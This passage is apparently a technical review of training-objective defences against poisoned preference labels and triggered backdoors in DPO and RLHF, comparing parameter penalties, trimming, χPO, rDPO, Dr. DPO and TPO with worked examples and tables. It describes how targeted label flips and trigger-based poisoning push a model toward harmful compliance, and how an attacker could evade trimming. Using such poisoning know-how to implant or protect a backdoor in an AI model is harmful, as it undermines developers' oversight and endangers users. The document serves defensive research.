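A clean outside reference could also help if the starting model has a backdoor. Suppose the starting model complies with 95% of triggered requests and the outside reference with 1%. A pair that prefers refusal on a triggered prompt then starts with a margin of −7.5β instead of zero. Its weight is 0.68 at β = 0.1 and almost 1 at β = 1, compared with 0.5 if the starting model is its own reference. But DPO gets this benefit only from pairs that include the trigger, and a developer who had those would already know about the attack. RLHF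 penalises distance from the clean reference on every prompt it samples, so it could weaken the backdoor without labels on triggered prompts, as long as some of those prompts appear in training.

A developer who can't tell which model is clean might anchor to several at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) replaces the single KL penalty with a weighted average of the penalties for each reference, and proves that the optimal model is

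π(y|x) ∝ π_ref,1(y|x)^(α₁) × … × π_ref,K(y|x)^(α_K) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The weights α add up to one, so the product of the reference models' probabilities is a weighted geometric mean, and a response to which any one of them assigns a very low probability stays fairly unlikely. For example, suppose a poisoned reference complies with 95% of triggered requests and a clean one complies with 1%. With equal weights, a neutral reward and only two possible responses, the combined model complies 30% of the time, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 48%. Adding a second clean reference lowers the rate to 11%.

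Combining the references weakens the poison but doesn't override it, because the method averages log-odds, which gives an extreme reference a large influence. If the poisoned model complies 99.99% of the time, the combined reference still complies 91% of the time. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't consider poisoning. In practice, the references would also need to come from separate data, because models fine-tuned on the same public dataset could all carry the same backdoor, and combining them would preserve it.

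## Which changes to the training objective make poisoning harder?

A poisoned label does the most damage under DPO when no honest label contradicts it, and raising β doesn't change the end result of training on such a label. Some researchers have therefore changed the anchor, while others have changed how much weight each label gets. Several of the resulting methods have been tested only on random label errors, which are a much easier test than labels an attacker chooses.

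### A second anchor, on the parameters

Nika and colleagues' theorems relied on a quadratic penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², which ordinary DPO lacks. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the team behind the label-flip attack described earlier tried that penalty as a defence. They kept the log-linear policy and judged a defence by how close training on poisoned data comes to plain DPO on clean data. Without any discarding of data, their bound is

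distance from the clean-trained model ≤ (A + λR) / (μ + λ)

A is the most the flips can change the average gradient. R is the radius of a region around the reference that training is assumed never to leave, and μ is the smallest curvature of the DPO loss in that region. The penalty adds λ to the curvature, which shrinks the effect of the attack. It also pulls the model away from what clean data would have taught it, which adds at most λR to the numerator.

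The right-hand side is a weighted average of R and A/μ, the bound without a penalty. Suppose μ is 0.02, R is 20 and A is 0.6, the largest value it can take when 30% of the labels are flipped and β = 1. The bound is then 30 with no penalty, 25 at λ = 0.02 and 20.9 at λ = 0.2, and it never falls below 20. But a developer who skipped preference training would also end up within 20 of the clean-trained model, by the definition of R. So when the attack is heavy, the bound can justify choosing penalized DPO over undefended DPO, but not over skipping preference training. The bound is a worst case, and real training may do better.

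The penalty has one advantage over β because it counteracts poisoned labels even where no honest labels do. Take a log-linear model with one feature that marks triggered, compliant answers, and suppose the feature's value differs by 1 between the two responses in each poisoned pair and is zero in all other pairs. If 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned, plain DPO at β = 1 raises the feature's weight without limit. With λ = 0.001, the weight stops at about 1.2, which multiplies the odds of complying by a little over three. A feature that half the pairs consistently support would reach 4.7. The penalty therefore limits what the model learns from rare features, whether the labels supporting them are poisoned or honest.

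### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

The same team combined the penalty with trimming. Before training, they scored each pair by how much flipping it would change the gradient. Flipping a pair doesn't change its score, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping it. Trimming discards the K highest-scoring pairs, where K is the developer's upper estimate of the number of flips. A softer version keeps those pairs at reduced weight, and neither version tries to identify which labels are false.

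Their main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, features from a small frozen embedding model, β = 1 and λ = 0.001. They flipped 48,000 labels in three ways: at random, on the highest-scoring pairs, and with a targeted attack whose combined gradient changes push the model towards a chosen target, roughly the opposite of what it would learn from the clean data. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) between the clean-trained model and each resulting model, averaged over held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each.

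| Training method | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trimming does very well in the middle column because the attacker and the defender ranked the pairs by the same score there, so trimming removed every flipped label. The remaining gap of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and trimming a clean dataset produces the same gap. Adding the penalty made the results worse.

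Against the targeted attack, trimming alone did more harm than good. It removed 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs and 27,768 unflipped ones, so the share of flipped labels fell only from 30% to 25%. An attacker who knew the trimming rule could avoid flipping any of the high-scoring pairs it removes, and the flips would then make up 43% of what was left. The team's guarantee covers such an attacker, but their experiments don't include one.

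The penalty accounted for most of the reduction in divergence under the targeted attack, cutting it from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming reduced it by a further 9.3%, and soft trimming by 4.9%. To check whether the scores mattered, the team kept the penalty but discarded the same number of pairs at random. The divergence was 0.009 higher than with trimming by score, so most of trimming's small contribution came from ranking pairs by score. On clean data and under random flips, discarding pairs at random worked slightly better than trimming by score.

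The penalty's success looks less impressive when compared with doing no preference training, which would have left the model slightly closer to the clean-trained result than the defence did. The target was the mirror image of the clean-trained model, with the reference halfway between them. The paper gives the distance from the target to the clean-trained model as 40.3, so the reference was about 20.2 from the clean-trained model. Attacked DPO ended 30.7 from the clean-trained model, and the best combination of trimming and penalty ended 21.2 from it.

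Distance in parameters isn't the same as distance in behaviour, and the paper doesn't report the reference model's own divergence, but the results for another method, WDPO, give a hint. WDPO was designed for shifts in the population of users. In this set-up, it adds a term that is also a quadratic pull towards the reference, about ten times as strong at the start of training. Its divergence was 0.096 on clean data and 0.103 under the targeted attack, the lowest in that comparison. Since flipping 30% of the labels barely changed the divergence, the model probably learned little from any of them.

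### Lower poisoning rates

The team acknowledge that 30% of the data is far more than most attackers could corrupt. They repeated the targeted attack at lower rates on three datasets, using 6,000 training pairs from each. UltraFeedback, the only new dataset here, uses labels from an AI model. Each table cell gives the figure for DPO first, then for DPO with the penalty. These divergences compare only two responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

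| Labels flipped | Stanford Human Preferences | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.023 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.040 | 0.083 / 0.065 | 0.049 / 0.030 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.043 | 0.120 / 0.072 | 0.071 / 0.032 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the penalty moved the model further from the clean result than the attack did. The two effects were equal in size at about 10% on one dataset and between 10% and 20% on the others. Adding trimming barely changed these figures. The team used a single value of λ, and a smaller one would presumably move the model less at low poisoning rates.

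None of these attacks used a trigger, although a penalty on rare features ought to help most against attacks that do. The divergence is measured on ordinary prompts, so it would not reflect a defence's success in stopping a backdoor. The break-even point is therefore best read as applying to attacks that try to change the model's behaviour on all prompts.

Developers won't know the true number of flipped labels. In a test with 20% of the labels flipped, the team varied the assumed number from zero to 32% of the data. The choice hardly mattered with the penalty in place, as the divergence on the Stanford data fell only from 0.039 to 0.036. Without the penalty, trimming got worse as the assumed number rose, with divergence increasing from 0.074 to 0.089.

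For a neural network the guarantee no longer holds, because the scores change during training and the loss can have many minima. In a test on a very small network, with eight hidden units on top of frozen features and 30% of the labels flipped, the ordering was the same as before, with 0.297 for trimming alone, 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.115 for the penalty with trimming. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. A network this small is weak evidence about language models, but it is mildly encouraging that the ordering held.

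### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak, so they add one based on the χ² divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the model's responses, while χ² averages the ratio itself, up to constants. The two penalties differ greatly for responses that the reference model rarely gives. If training raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, then at β = 0.1 the KL penalty is 0.39 units of reward and the χ² penalty is 125.

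Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), penalises the sum of the two divergences. The derivation then runs as it does for DPO, except that the optimal model's ratio z satisfies r = β(z + log z) plus the constant that cancels. The loss is

L = − average over pairs of log σ( clip[ βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ] ), where φ(z) = z + log z

In DPO, φ(z) is log z and there is no clipping. χPO needs the KL part because a pure χ² penalty can push a response's probability to zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds. Clipping keeps the margin between −2R_max and 2R_max, where R_max is the highest true reward the developer thinks possible and zero is the lowest.

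With rewards in that range, the model that maximises reward minus both penalties gives each response at most 1 + R_max/β times the probability that the reference model gives it. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000, respectively.

In an example adapted from Huang and colleagues, the reference model gives a safe answer half the time, a harmful one once in 2,000, and useless ones otherwise. A faulty reward model scores the harmful answer 1, the safe answer 0.5 and the rest 0. At β = 0.05, a model trained with the KL penalty alone gives the harmful answer 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the combined penalty.

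Huang and colleagues studied unintentional statistical error, but the limit depends only on the range of the rewards, so it also holds for a poisoned reward model. Unlike a cap on average drift, it applies to each prompt separately, including prompts that contain the trigger. In theory, this is the strongest protection that any of these changes provides.

This change also limits good answers. A whole response can become at most 11 times as likely as under the reference model, so the trained model stays within 2.4 nats of the reference on every prompt, and a good answer that the reference rarely gives will remain rare. A lower β loosens the limit for both good and bad answers.

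The limit also assumes that training maximises reward minus penalty over all possible responses. RLHF is designed to do that, but the χPO loss, like DPO's, covers only the responses in the dataset. In the earlier three-response example, where most of the probability moved to the unlabelled C, φ falls equally for A and B, so the χPO loss doesn't change either.

Huang and colleagues exclude such a model by assuming that βφ never differs by more than a fixed amount between any two responses. They suggest controlling that amount with clipping, but the clipping in the loss applies only to labelled pairs. A developer who wants the full protection would do better to use RLHF with the χ² penalty, which they also analyse.

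### Unanimous poison under χPO

In the two-response example, the reference refuses with probability 0.9 and every label favours the harmful answer. Without clipping, a model fully trained with χPO always complies, just as it does with DPO. The harmful answer's ratio can't exceed 10, but the logarithm of the refusal's ratio falls without limit as that ratio approaches zero, so the margin can always grow.

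With clipping, the gradient becomes zero once the margin reaches 2R_max, so training on the pair stops. The table gives the harmful answer's probability at that point for R_max = 1. It also includes clipped DPO for comparison, since clipping would give DPO a finite limit too.

| Reference probability of the harmful answer | β | Clipped DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
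| 0.1 | 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.002 |

At the customary β of 0.1, when every preference label favors the harmful answer, clipped DPO raises that answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty, while χPO limits it to 1 in 500. χPO's protection depends on how reliably the reference model already refuses. If the reference gives the harmful answer a tenth of the time, χPO at the same β offers no protection, because the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's has little room to grow.

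Even without clipping, χPO would probably resist poison that promotes rare answers. In the case from the last row, the push towards the harmful answer falls to a tenth of its initial strength by the time the answer's probability reaches about 0.6%, then shrinks roughly exponentially with the ratio. Unlimited training would still lead to full compliance, but no realistic training run would get that far.

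Clipping also removes the gradient from any pair whose label the model contradicts by more than 2R_max. If poison elsewhere in the data has already moved the model that far from an honest label, that label can no longer correct it.

### What the χPO guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the trained model's average reward can fall below that of any model π* a developer might have wanted. The shortfall is at most of the order of √(C/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the reward range and the size of the model class. Here n is the number of preference pairs, and C is the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π*. C is small if the reference model often produces the kinds of responses that π* gives. For DPO, the corresponding number depends on the worst-covered model in the whole class and may be enormous. They also prove that a popular alternative,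 adding a term to DPO that trains the model to imitate the reference's responses, doesn't achieve the same guarantee for general model classes.

The reward is learned from the reference model's responses, and the χ² divergence limits how much the reward's mean squared error can grow when a different model chooses the responses. The proof relies on this limit, which KL does not provide. Huang and colleagues then show that the error shrinks as honest labels accumulate, so this last step fails if some labels are poisoned.

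Much of the argument holds without that step. If poisoning leaves a root-mean-square error of e in the reward differences, the same inequalities bound the shortfall at the order of e√C for a suitable β, so the bound grows only in proportion to the error. But e is averaged over prompts. If poison makes the reward wrong by 3 units on one prompt in 10,000, e is only 0.03, and the bound allows a model that misbehaves on every one of those prompts. The limit on the ratio is therefore more useful against a triggered attack.

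The experiments used no poisoned data. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts with χPO and with DPO, using the same learning rate and other shared settings for both, and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. At β = 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons after one epoch and DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the error. After four epochs, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate fell to 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four, whereas χPO's stayed between 50% and 53%.

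χPO barely improved on DPO's best result but was much more resistant to overtraining. Part of this resistance comes from χPO's stronger anchoring at any given β, and its models did stay closer to the reference model. Comparing the two methods at equal drift from the reference would be fairer. Still, resistance to overtraining is relevant to poisoning, because training for more epochs also made DPO easier to poison in Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests.

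### Correcting for random errors

Other changes leave the anchor alone and alter the weight of each label. rDPO, from *Provably Robust DPO*, corrects for random label noise at an assumed rate ε. Writing ℓ(m) for the DPO loss at margin m, it uses

[ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels, on average, what random flips add. In the two-response example, it has the same effect as replacing q, the share of labels that favour the harmful answer, with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If careful annotators would favour that answer 10% of the time and 30% of labels are then flipped at random, q rises to 34%, and the correction brings it back to 10%.

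If an attacker chose the flips, the same formula strengthens the poisoning. With ε at 0.3, it treats a pair with 60% of its labels poisoned as if 75% were. At β = 0.5, that raises the harmful answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.50. The correction does even more harm when all of a pair's labels are poisoned. The only thing that slows DPO on such a pair is that its weight falls from 0.5 towards zero as the model fits the pair, whereas rDPO's weight starts at 1.25 and never falls below 0.75.

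Dr. DPO, another method for noisy data, reduces the weight of pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that they are mislabelled. At its usual setting, it multiplies each pair's weight by the probability that the model already gives the pair's label. This helps if the model learns the pattern in the clean pairs first. If it learns the poison first, the clean pairs have high losses and lose their influence.

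*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* ran both methods through its main experiment and told rDPO the true flip rate.

| Training method | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

rDPO was by far the best method for random flips and the worst for targeted ones, where its divergence was almost four times that of undefended DPO. A developer who chose a defence by testing it on random noise would have picked the most dangerous option in the comparison. The flip rate was extreme, but rDPO gave no real protection at the lower rates in Fu and colleagues' benchmark either.

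### Assuming that any label might be wrong

*TPO* is more cautious than rDPO, which assumes a fixed error rate. It allows for an adversary who may reverse each label with any probability up to ρ, and it trains against the worst case. Reversing a label raises the loss only when the margin is positive, meaning that the model already ranks the two responses as labelled, so the worst-case probability is ρ for those labels and zero otherwise. This adds ρ times the margin to the DPO loss for those labels. TPO also has two further components, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the mix of user groups.

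The extra term gives even a unanimous label a finite target margin, log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 at ρ = 0.1. Treating labels as 90% certain sets the same limit, which is too loose to help at β = 0.1. ρ would have to be about 0.45 to keep the harmful answer in the two-response example from becoming the more likely one, and the model would then learn very little from unpoisoned labels. *TPO* set ρ between 0 and 0.05 in its tests of general ability, and its benchmark scores were mostly level with DPO's or slightly higher, so small values seem to do little harm.

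TPO does better on contested pairs because it ignores narrow majorities. At ρ = 0.1, the model stays at its reference for any split between about 44% and 56%. With 55% of the labels poisoned and β at 0.1, DPO raises the probability of the harmful answer from 0.10 to 0.45, while TPO leaves it at 0.10. With 60% poisoned, the probability reaches 0.87 under DPO and 0.36 under TPO. TPO therefore helps against an attacker who can only just outvote the honest annotators, but it makes no noticeable difference against one who poisons pairs with a single label.

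*TPO* tested poisoning on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with two ways of choosing which preference pairs to flip. When the pairs were chosen at random, rDPO did best, as expected from its design, and TPO generally did better than plain DPO. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest reward margins, which are the clearest cases, Dr. DPO was strong at low poisoning rates and TPO beat every other method at higher rates. All the methods got worse as the rate rose.

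Dr. DPO's good results conflict with its poor results in the log-linear experiments, but the attacks differ. Reversing the clearest cases creates labels to which a model trained mostly on honest data will assign low probability, and Dr. DPO is designed to discount such labels. The targeted attack chose flips that reinforce one another, so the model could learn them as a pattern.

The Llama tests measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly, which is weak evidence of what it would write when asked for something harmful. They also included no triggers, so they didn't test the case where poisoned labels are counteracted the least.
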